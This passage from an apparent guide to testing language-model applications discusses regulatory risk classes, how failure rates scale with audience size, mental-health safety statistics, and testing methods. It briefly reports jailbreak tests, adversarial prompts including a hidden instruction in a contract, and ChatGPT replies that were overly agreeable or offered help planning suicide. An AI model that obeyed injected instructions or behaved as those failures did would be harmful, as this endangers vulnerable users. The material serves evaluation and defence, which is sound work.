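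Adding points into a single score can hide high stakes, even though a score looks more exact than a list. The questions about impact, including reversibility and duration, carry at most 52 of the 169 points, while those about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. Real systems always score some points elsewhere, but severe and irreversible harm is not enough by itself to put a system in the top class.

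The tool also takes 15% off the risk score if a department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for mitigation. A system with 90 points for risk starts at 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, that would remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision, even though a wrong decision would have the same consequences.

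Under the instructions, staff who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows little about its system could therefore end up in a lower class than one that has studied the risks. A developer who borrows this method should instead assume a high score until there is evidence for a lower one.

### The EU's high-risk class

The EU AI Act classifies an application as high-risk in either of two cases. An application qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside body's assessment under certain EU product laws, as many medical devices do. It also qualifies if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists particular uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services,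 for instance, Annex III lists credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients.

A use on that list can be exempt from the class if it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. An application that profiles people never qualifies. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout could be exempt, but software that ranks the candidates could not.

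High-risk status brings duties on both testing and human oversight. Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks from the intended use and from misuse it can reasonably foresee. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Like Google, the EU leaves the thresholds to the developer. Setting them is hard for errors such as wrong doses and harder for harms such as discrimination. In *EC consultation on High Risk AI*, a 2025 response to an EU consultation, the Brussels research group d.pia.lab complained that the concept of a risk to fundamental rights, on which Article 9 depends, remains unclear.

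Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with their own knowledge or the available evidence. This oversight is weaker than expert review, since an overseer may watch a system without approving every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

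Some organisations that use a high-risk system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, in addition to any checks by the developer. This rule, Article 27 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use such systems to score credit or price life and health insurance.

None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were due to start in August 2026, but on June 29 the Council of the EU adopted a delay until December 2, 2027, as Shumaker reported in *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same package moves machinery mainly under its own product rules. In *EU approves delays and other amendments to certain EU AI Act obligations* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep classifying their systems, since most of the Act's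 direction is unchanged. That is sensible for a developer starting work now, because the product could easily still be on sale when the duties begin.

### Decision-support software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removes some decision-support software from its control if the software meets four criteria:

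- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

A dosing assistant that shows a doctor the child's weight, the formula and the guideline might qualify. The same assistant would not qualify if it advised parents, because they are not health professionals. Dosing tools often produce a single number, and the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria treated software that gave one recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if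 only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Software that remains a device goes into one of three classes. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices usually need clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval, normally with clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. Of the four systems, this one most directly requires stronger evidence as the stakes rise.

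The US exemption also gives the most credit for expert review. When a doctor can check the recommendation, the developer may not need to show the FDA any test results. The EU requires both testing and oversight, so expert review can't replace testing. The American approach makes sense only if doctors catch most of the errors, and the evidence for this is mixed, as a later section discusses. Even a willing doctor may struggle to check a dose recommended by a language model, because the model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at that dose.

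### Sorting by field or by function

A hospital's appointment bot and its dosing assistant are both healthcare applications. If the bot books the wrong day, the patient loses a morning, but if the assistant misplaces a decimal point, the patient may die. Sorting applications by function rather than by field distinguishes between them. Current rules mostly put the two applications in separate categories.

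| Rules | Appointment bot | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Arguably in a high-risk field, but review only encouraged | Review by a professional, and disclosure |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Not high-risk, unless it interprets symptoms or sets priority on a waiting list | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk, unless it does something listed, such as triaging emergency patients | Usually high-risk as a medical device |
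| FDA | Not a device, because the law excludes software for appointment schedules | A device, unless it meets the four criteria |

The argument for sorting applications by field is that it is simple and hard to evade. A developer knows that a product is for hospitals long before deciding what it will do. A broad field also covers related tasks that nobody planned, which is useful with language models because most applications can do far more than their developers intended.

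Sorting applications by field wastes effort, however. If a hospital has to treat every chatbot like a dosing assistant, its doctors will spend hours approving messages about parking, and it will have less time for the dosing assistant. Sorting by field can also miss serious harm in other fields. A companion chatbot is classed as entertainment, but a cruel reply to a suicidal user is as grave as many medical errors.

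Function is therefore the better basis for deciding how much testing and review to do, though it is harder to apply. According to Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not cover a chatbot that directs people to government websites but does cover one that recommends a course of action to an official, even though both could use the same model and documents.

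The boundary is less clear when a conversation can cross it. Anthropic exempts general information that the application does not apply to someone's circumstances. A statement that adults usually take 500 mg to 1,000 mg of paracetamol is general, but a worried user with a headache may treat it as advice. The appointment bot can also cross the boundary if a patient writes, "I have chest pain, is Thursday soon enough?", because answering yes is a medical judgement. Its developer should test how the bot responds to messages like this, even though the product has low stakes overall.

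The rules also differ on outputs that inform a decision but don't make it. Canada includes a summary of a client's file that an official uses to decide on eligibility. Anthropic excludes internal summaries and research that are not the final recommendation, and the EU may exempt work that only prepares for an assessment. Canada's approach is safer here. The argument for excluding summaries is that a person still makes the decision, but that person may never see what a summary leaves out. If a contract summary omits the renewal clause, a lawyer who reads only the summary can't correct the omission.

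Exemptions for arithmetic leave a similar gap. Anthropic exempts the use of a fixed formula where the model exercises no judgement about the individual, and Canada's directive excludes systems that automate calculations. These exemptions are reasonable for ordinary code but not for a language model, which can miscalculate a dose even when the task requires no judgement.

### When users raise the stakes

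An application's function can also change after release, sometimes because the operator changes it. The Dutch government's guide, *AI Impact assessment 2.0* (2023), calls for a new assessment when an organisation uses a system for a different purpose, such as when it also uses an image-recognition model for ships on other vehicles. Canada requires a new assessment when a department uses a system for another service or changes the group of people it affects. These rules work because the operator knows about the change.

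People may use an application for higher-stakes tasks than it was built for, without telling the developer. Someone may ask a study aid for nursing students about a dose for a real patient, or paste a real eviction notice into a tool for practising English. People in distress confide in ChatGPT, though OpenAI built it as a general assistant. Such requests can cause most of the harm even if they are a tiny share of use.

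Suppose that students send the study aid a million questions a month. One answer in 100 is wrong, and each wrong answer wastes an average of $1 of study time. Now suppose that 500 of the questions are about real patients, that one answer in 50 to these is wrong, and that each wrong answer causes an average of $5,000 of harm. Wrong answers to the ordinary questions then cause about $10,000 of harm a month, and wrong answers to the patient questions cause $50,000. The patient questions are 0.05% of the total but account for more than 80% of the harm. A random sample of 1,000 questions would probably contain none of them.

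A label that says "for education only" does not change this calculation unless it changes what users do. A developer can look for graver uses by searching conversations, with proper privacy protections, for signs such as a patient's weight or a court date. Interviews with users before release may also reveal some. The developer must then either block these requests, which risks blocking legitimate ones too, or test the application to the standard that the graver use requires. Making the nursing aid refuse to calculate doses for real patients is only a partial solution, because a student can describe a real patient as a practice case. Even if ordinary code does the arithmetic, the developer should test the rest of each answer as if a patient might depend on it.

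## Size and variety of the audience

A larger audience gives a rare failure more chances to happen. Perhaps none of 200 nursing students using a study aid will ever ask it about a real patient, but among 200,000, somebody probably will every day. If the new users differ from the original ones, failures can also become more likely on each use. The application therefore needs a lower failure rate as its audience grows, and new kinds of test case if that audience also becomes more varied.

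### Repetition

The first half of the earlier formula for expected harm gives the expected number of failures, meaning harmful outputs. With N for the number of uses in some period and p for the probability of a failure on each use, it is:

**expected failures = Np**

The chance of at least one failure takes another step. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If each use fails or succeeds independently of the others, all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is the remainder:

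**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose an application receives a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of failing. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of no failures is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The chance of exactly one failure is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. In the table, p stays at one in a million and the number of uses changes.

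| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When a product has few users, doubling the number of uses roughly doubles the chance of a failure. When it has a very large number of users, some failure is almost certain, so the developer needs to ask how often the product will fail and how badly.

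N is the number of uses, which can be much larger than the number of users. By mid-2025, ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 per user, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. At one failure per million messages, there would be 18,000 failures a week, but a developer who used the number of users as N would expect only 700.

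Whether to count messages, conversations or users depends on the harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can have a different meaning after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. For harms like this, it makes more sense to count conversations or users, because no single message contains the whole problem.

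The formula for the chance of at least one failure also assumes that failures are independent, but a bad update can cause many at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. Suppose an application with a million queries a day works perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day a faulty update spoils one answer in 1,000. Averaged over all the days, p is still one in a million and the expected number of failures is still one a day. But the chance of a failure on any given day is only 0.1%, not 63%, and there are about 1,000 failures on the bad day. A developer who has seen no failures for a year can't conclude that the application is safe from this kind of fault.

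### Variety

The p in these formulas is an average over everything users send. For each kind of use, the developer multiplies its share of the total by its failure rate, then adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical study aid, first in a pilot at one nursing school and then after its public release.

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share in the pilot | Share after release |
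|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary study questions | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Questions in an untested language | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Messages from people in crisis | 1 in 100 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Deliberate attacks | 1 in 20 | 0% | 0.05% |
| All uses (p) | | 1 in 100,000 | About 5 in 100,000 |

The application is the same in both columns, but p is five times higher after release. If monthly uses grow 100-fold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, expected failures grow 500-fold, from 0.1 to about 50 a month. Attacks make up one use in 2,000 and account for about half of the failures.

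An audience can grow without becoming much more varied. An accounting firm that extends a tool from 500 of its accountants to 5,000 multiplies N by ten but probably changes p very little. A small audience can also have a high p, such as 300 patients using a chatbot at an eating-disorder clinic. The developer therefore has to find out who the users will be as well as how many there will be.

Attackers can raise p a great deal, depending on the model. OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, produced forbidden content in 31.7% of these tests, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, released that November. In the jailbreak test reported a few weeks earlier in OpenAI's *Addendum to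 GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model failed only 3% to 7% of the time, depending on the category. The failure rate under attack therefore seems to depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, and the developer of a public application can't control which attacks people will try.

Children will also use most popular chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and that 12% have turned to them for emotional support or advice. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. With the protections on, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Accounts registered to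 adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A developer who relies on users' stated ages should therefore assume that some children will get the adult version.

The institute also found that alerts to parents came late or not at all. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, OpenAI replied that the tests misrepresented its safeguards. It said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, and that most of the tests had probably ended before the linking finished. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The delay might explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals.

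A large audience also uses an application in ways nobody planned for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that ChatGPT offered to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide, and that OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI has since used AI judges to look for unexpected failures across millions of conversations in several languages, and users appeared not to have noticed some of the problems this uncovered.

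Even among ordinary users, the rate of problems varies with the subject. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange could lead users to distorted beliefs, or to judgements and actions that were not really their own. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. They most often involved people who repeatedly asked for guidance on personal and emotional decisions. These are rates of potential harm, and the researchers did not follow users to see what happened. Still, if many people start using a coding assistant for relationship advice, its old failure rate probably no longer applies.

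### People in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures on one kind of rare user. It estimates the share of users who show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people.

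| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would overstate the total. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

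All of these figures count situations, not harmful outputs. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she is planning suicide is one of the 1.2 million even if the reply is exactly what a psychiatrist would want. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from people having such thoughts.

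The number of harmful outputs also depends on how often ChatGPT replies badly in these situations, and OpenAI did not publish that rate. It reported only that an October 2025 update had cut the share of replies falling short of its guidelines by an estimated 65% for psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a bad reply each week, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 still getting one. If 1% had, it would leave 4,200. A reply can also break a guideline without doing any harm, so the unpublished rate would be an upper limit on the rate of harmful replies, provided the guidelines cover every harmful reply.

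Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, nor its May 2026 update on recognising context gave new figures for the share of users showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning, though both described new safety work. ChatGPT's audience has meanwhile grown by half, to more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If the shares had stayed the same, 840,000 people a week would now show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The shares may well have changed, since both the users and the model are different now.

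### Measuring rare situations

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures these situations can have a large effect on the numbers. The same problem makes an off-topic filter block many legitimate requests, but it is worse here because the situations are rarer. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag 693 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, and someone who took the flagged share as the true share would report 1.07%, about fifteen times too high.

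A developer can subtract false alarms from its count, but only if it knows their rate very precisely. If the detector wrongly flags 0.15% of the other users and the developer believes the rate is 0.10%, the estimate will be too high by about 500 people per million, compared with the 700 it was supposed to count. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

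A pilot may include nobody in crisis. In a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users, there is about a 50% chance that nobody will show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a 22% chance that nobody will show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A developer could therefore see no bad replies to people in crisis only because none took part, and learn nothing about how the application treats them.

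Bad replies to these people are rarer still. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI compared it with its predecessor by giving each to some real users. Because bad replies were uncommon and the trials relatively small, the results had "wide error bars". Suppose a trial has 100,000 users, 150 of them mention suicidal plans, and 2% of those get a bad reply. That is three people, and chance alone could easily make it one or six. Methods for estimating such low rates exist, but they need far more data than most developers have.

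OpenAI therefore also uses conversations that it collects in advance and chooses because they are likely to produce bad replies. It has a set of more than 1,000 for each of the three areas. An automatic grader compared each reply with the company's guidelines.

| Area | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% met the guidelines | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
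| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

A test set like this gives the developer a thousand relevant cases at once, so it is good for finding weaknesses and comparing versions. But the 9% failure rate on suicide does not apply to ordinary use. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The older model was therefore likely to score poorly, and a different model could score better partly because its failures are on other cases.

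A model can score worse than its predecessor on difficult test conversations but do better in live traffic. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on its mental health tests, down from 94.4% for its predecessor. In early live measurements, the new model did slightly better, though with low statistical confidence. The test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so a model can plausibly get worse at these while getting better at ordinary ones. A developer needs both measurements, because live traffic shows how the model performs with real users and the difficult conversations produce enough failures to study.

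In a separate check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply has a right answer and the clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, this level of agreement means each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models could then come from the choice of clinician. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differing professional views on how directly to challenge a delusion or how soon to suggest a hotline, rather than error. A developer in this area needs several reviewers per reply and should report how often they disagree.

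Finding the bad replies also creates more work as the audience grows. A small OpenAI team that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. If a detector flags one user in 1,000, staff have ten people to look into when a product has 10,000 users and 100,000 when it has 100 million.

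### Is it fair to test small products less?

Suppose one study aid has 1,000 users and another has 10 million. Both give a harmful answer to one question in 10,000, and each student asks 240 questions a year. Every student then has about a 2.4% chance of getting at least one harmful answer during the year, regardless of how many others use the same aid. If the smaller developer tests less because its audience is small, and misses faults that the larger one would have fixed, each of its students faces a higher risk for a reason that has nothing to do with them, which seems unfair.

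The usual reply is that testing should go where it prevents the most harm. Suppose another $100,000 of testing would halve the failure rate of either product. The small aid answers 240,000 questions a year and gives 24 harmful answers, so the testing would prevent 12 of them at about $8,300 each. The large aid answers 2.4 billion questions and gives 240,000 harmful answers, so the same testing would prevent 120,000 at less than $1 each. If a harmful answer costs a student $100 on average, the testing is worth buying for the large aid but not for the small one. This calculation gives every student's harm equal weight and favours the large aid only because the money protects more people there.

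Requiring equal spending could also hurt the students it is meant to protect. The testing would cost $100 per user of the small aid and one cent per user of the large one. The smaller developer might withdraw its product, and if it was the only study aid in the students' language, they would have to use a worse one or none.

This reply is persuasive when the harms are minor, but it does not justify light testing for every small product. With the same figures, testing pays for itself within a year if the average harm exceeds about $8,300. The average harm from a dosing tool for one children's ward could easily be greater than that, so even a developer who cares only about total harm should test such a tool thoroughly.

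The calculation also goes wrong when every small developer does it alone. Ten thousand study aids with 1,000 users each together have 10 million users and, at the same failure rate, give 240,000 harmful answers a year. Each developer may reasonably decide that $100,000 of testing is too much, yet together they do as much harm as the large product. If most of them use the same model and it has the same fault in all of them, they could share the cost of finding it, at $10 each. The model's maker could also pay for those tests. Each developer would still have to test its own instructions and documents.

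Developers of small products also learn less about harms from user complaints. Two harmful answers a month may produce no complaints, while 20,000 will almost certainly produce some, so the large developer can fix some of the problems its tests missed. The small one may never hear about them. It therefore has reason to do more before release than the total-harm calculation suggests, at least for harms that users would not notice themselves.

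Total harm is an incomplete standard for large products too, because benefits also grow with use. A product with 18 billion messages a week would need a failure rate below about one in 94 billion messages to cause no more than ten serious harms a year, and no developer could show that by testing. Splitting the product into a thousand smaller ones would make the limit easier to meet without making any user safer. A large audience is therefore a reason to spend more on reducing p, but not by itself a reason to keep an application off the market.

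The fairest rule is to set a maximum risk per use that depends on the stakes and applies to products of every size, and to expect developers of large products to test further wherever this would prevent enough harm to justify the cost. Users usually can't see how much testing a product has had, so choosing a small product doesn't mean they have accepted a higher risk. A small developer that can't afford to test a free text box in five languages could still meet the limit, with far fewer tests, by offering a menu in one language instead.

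## What deeper testing adds

A limit on the risk per use is only useful if the developer can check whether an application meets it. The depth of testing depends on the number, difficulty and variety of the test cases, the assessors' expertise and how often the developer repeats the tests. The table lists six kinds of testing, roughly in order of increasing cost, with examples for the law-firm summariser.

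| Kind of testing | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small benchmark of typical inputs | Common errors, such as wrong names or dates | Rare errors and deliberate attacks |
| Adversarial inputs | Obedience to an instruction hidden in a contract | Ordinary errors |
| Test sets written by specialists | A missing renewal clause in a summary that reads well | Anything the specialists did not think of |
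| Trials with real users | Lawyers who upload only half of a contract | Rare failures, and harm that appears later |
| Limited release | Trouble with real deadlines and badly scanned documents | Errors that nobody notices |
| Monitoring and repeat tests | Faults that arrive with a new model | Anything the developer is not looking for |

### From typical inputs to monitoring

The developer could start with 50 ordinary contracts and a list of the facts that each summary should contain. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A test of this size quickly shows whether the application can do its basic job, and it is easy to rerun. It reveals little about rare failures, which take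 far more cases to detect. It also works poorly for long conversations, because fixed prompts can't adapt to the application's replies.

Much of the public evidence on the more expensive methods comes from a pilot in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications, including a hospital's report summariser and an airport's chatbot. Most of the firms used a few hundred test cases, and many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The organisers chose not to see the results, so the pilot is good evidence of how people test applications but not of how many failures each method finds.

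One of the 17 was CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai, a British testing firm, first tested it with public collections of attacks, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another. It then added 386 handwritten prompts, some with doctored content or the subtle wording of a scam. According to IMDA, the public attacks gave broad coverage, but the handwritten ones were essential for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate. This is plausible, because general collections are unlikely to test whether a scammer can get the service to label a fraudulent message as genuine.

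Attackers also adapt their prompts to a chatbot's answers. The firm PRISM Eval used software that did the same when it tested Changi Airport's chatbot. This can uncover failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But a tester trying to provoke hate speech may not notice ordinary errors, such as the chatbot sending a passenger to the wrong terminal.

Other errors look right to anyone but a specialist. In late 2024, IMDA and its partners asked experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies, to test language models for cultural bias in their own languages. The experts found bias in responses to everyday requests as well as to deliberate attacks, often as stereotypes about women and caregiving. A general tester working in English would probably have missed much of it. Specialists are expensive, though, and AI Verify Foundation warns that organisations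 underestimate how much specialist time testing takes.

Even specialists can misjudge what users will send. A shadow deployment, which Zhou recommends for high-risk uses, is a safe way to find out. The law firm could run its summariser on every new contract for a month while its lawyers write their own summaries as usual, and then compare the two. Nobody acts on the tool's summaries, so its errors do no harm, but the comparison also can't show whether lawyers who have a summary stop reading the contract. A trial in which they use the tool could show this, but a two-week trial with 20 volunteers may never include an unusual contract and will end long before anyone misses a renewal date.

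In a limited release, part of the intended audience uses the application for real work. Zhou advises setting the stopping criteria beforehand. For example, the law firm might decide to stop if its lawyers find more than two missing clauses in the first 500 summaries. Without such a rule, it is easy to explain away each failure. The count includes only the omissions that the lawyers notice.

After the full release, the developer can track complaints, refusals and changes in what people ask, and repeat earlier tests. Zhou proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. The new answers can be worded differently as long as they contain the required facts. This set becomes less informative once the application passes everything in it, so the developer should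 keep adding failures. Monitoring can find failures that no earlier test revealed, but only after users have encountered them.

### Why public benchmarks fit products poorly

Reusing an existing benchmark is cheaper than writing a new one, yet testers in the Singapore pilot used benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications. They used product-specific data on nine and simulated situations on ten.

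An application's worst failures are often specific to it. IMDA lists no public benchmark for leaks of private data, because what counts as a leak depends on the records the application can access. For example, only a bank can write the question that tests whether its chatbot will reveal a particular customer's balance.

The questions may also take the wrong form. Goh and colleagues point out that SafetyBench, a public benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. Other benchmarks test the model without the product's filters, or contain questions that may have been in its training data. Benchmarks may also miss local language and law. One of GovTech's example prompts is a request in colloquial Singaporean English for a supplier of "kpods", which are drug-laced vapes. A benchmark written in the United States probably wouldn't include it.

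Public benchmarks can still give a quick first look at a product, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) accepts them as a starting point. It advises testing a product by accessing it the way its users do, with the same tools and any memory of earlier sessions.

Finding or producing suitable data for a custom test set was a problem for 13 of the 17 applications in the pilot. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people still had to label some of them afresh. A developer can also get more test cases from a small set by altering it. To test an assistant for anti-money-laundering work, the firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries, removed some values, and added numerical and logical errors.

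Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. A scheme to accredit testing firms was due to start by the third quarter of 2026, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported. Both could make results easier to compare, but a competent firm that follows a standard method can still test for the wrong risk.

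### Checking a model that scores the answers

Reading tens of thousands of answers is impractical, so most testers in the pilot used another language model to score them. IMDA warns that a model used as a judge may score the same answer differently on different runs, prefer longer answers or miss the same nuances as the application. PwC, one of the testing firms, adds that a judge from the same family as the application's model could be biased, although it had not seen this in its own work.

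The developer therefore has to compare the judge's labels with those of qualified people, and a single figure for agreement is not enough. Suppose people read 200 answers and find four harmful ones. A judge that labels every answer safe will agree with them 98% of the time and miss all four. The developer needs to measure both the share of harmful answers the judge catches and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Four harmful answers are too few to measure the first share, so the sample should include more, even if someone has to write them. A new version of the judge needs the same check because it may label answers differently.

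People also have to confirm that the judge measures the right thing. AI Verify Foundation notes that a "faithfulness" score can mean either that the source supports every statement or only that it contradicts none. A summary that adds a follow-up appointment not mentioned in the patient's records fails the first test but passes the second. Completeness scores can also mislead. A summary that includes 19 of 20 facts from a colonoscopy report may score 95%, but it would be unacceptable if the missing fact were the number of polyps.

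Changi General Hospital's tool summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and makes recommendations based on US guidelines (AI Verify Foundation, *Medical Report Summarisation*, 2025). The testing firm SoftServe first compared the tool's final output with an expert's answer. It then used ordinary code to check whether the tool had extracted the right facts and whether the guideline's decision tree led from those facts to the same recommendation.

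Checking the facts separately can expose an error even when the recommendation is correct. The US guidelines give the same follow-up interval for three small adenomas, a common type of polyp, as for four. If the tool counts one adenoma too many, a patient with three still gets the right advice, but a patient with two would be called back years too early.

### GovTech's two public chatbots

Goh and colleagues tested two chatbots that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, was preparing for public use. They began with general lists of AI risks and narrowed them to the three groups that mattered most for a government body. Undesirable content, such as hate speech, could distress users or damage the agency's reputation. Legal, financial or medical advice could cause physical or financial harm, especially because people may trust a government chatbot. Political content could make the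 public service look partisan.

The researchers divided these groups further so that each team could skip tests that did not apply to its product. They also graded some harms by severity. A derogatory stereotype, for instance, is less serious than a call for violence. The test prompts included local slang and followed Singapore's legal definitions.

Goh and colleagues sent the prompts to the complete applications, including any filters, and judged only the replies. The two chatbots responded quite differently because their configurations and purposes differed, and a model judge was the most effective way to recognise their refusals. The tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to fix them before release. But Goh and colleagues published no scores, so it is unclear whether the 33,600 harder prompts revealed anything that the 1,600 basic ones missed.

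The tests are also less varied than the larger number, 33,600, suggests, because it counts 21 versions of each basic prompt, made with attack templates. These versions test resistance to attacks well, but they add no new subjects. If none of the basic prompts is about a child's dose, none of the 33,600 is either. Each prompt is also meant to target one risk. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but it leaves out requests that involve several rules at once, where Liu and colleagues found far more failures.

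A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, so Goh and colleagues say developers must measure usefulness separately. They add that a chatbot with a poor score could still be released if something outside the model, such as a login requirement, makes attacks less likely.

GovTech has since built a testing service called Litmus, which has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95%. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. IMDA defends this mark by arguing that most users are benign and no application can resist every attack. But it says that a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. This rule matters more than the pass mark, because even one reply recommending a dangerous dose is unacceptable in an application where 80 mildly rude replies may be tolerable.

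Like Google, IMDA advises developers to set pass marks before testing, and it adds that they should document the evidence for any later change. Where no absolute standard exists, they can compare the application with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

### Zhou's clinical-research assistant

Zhou goes further than GovTech by linking each risk to the part of the application where it should be tested. His example is an assistant inside software for running clinical studies. It answers staff questions about how to use and configure the software but should not give clinical advice.

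The framework has three layers. The guardrail layer contains the filters and rules on what the assistant may accept or produce. The orchestration layer finds documents, builds the prompt and processes the model's answer. The system layer covers the interface, logs and monitoring.

| Risk | Example failure | Main test | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
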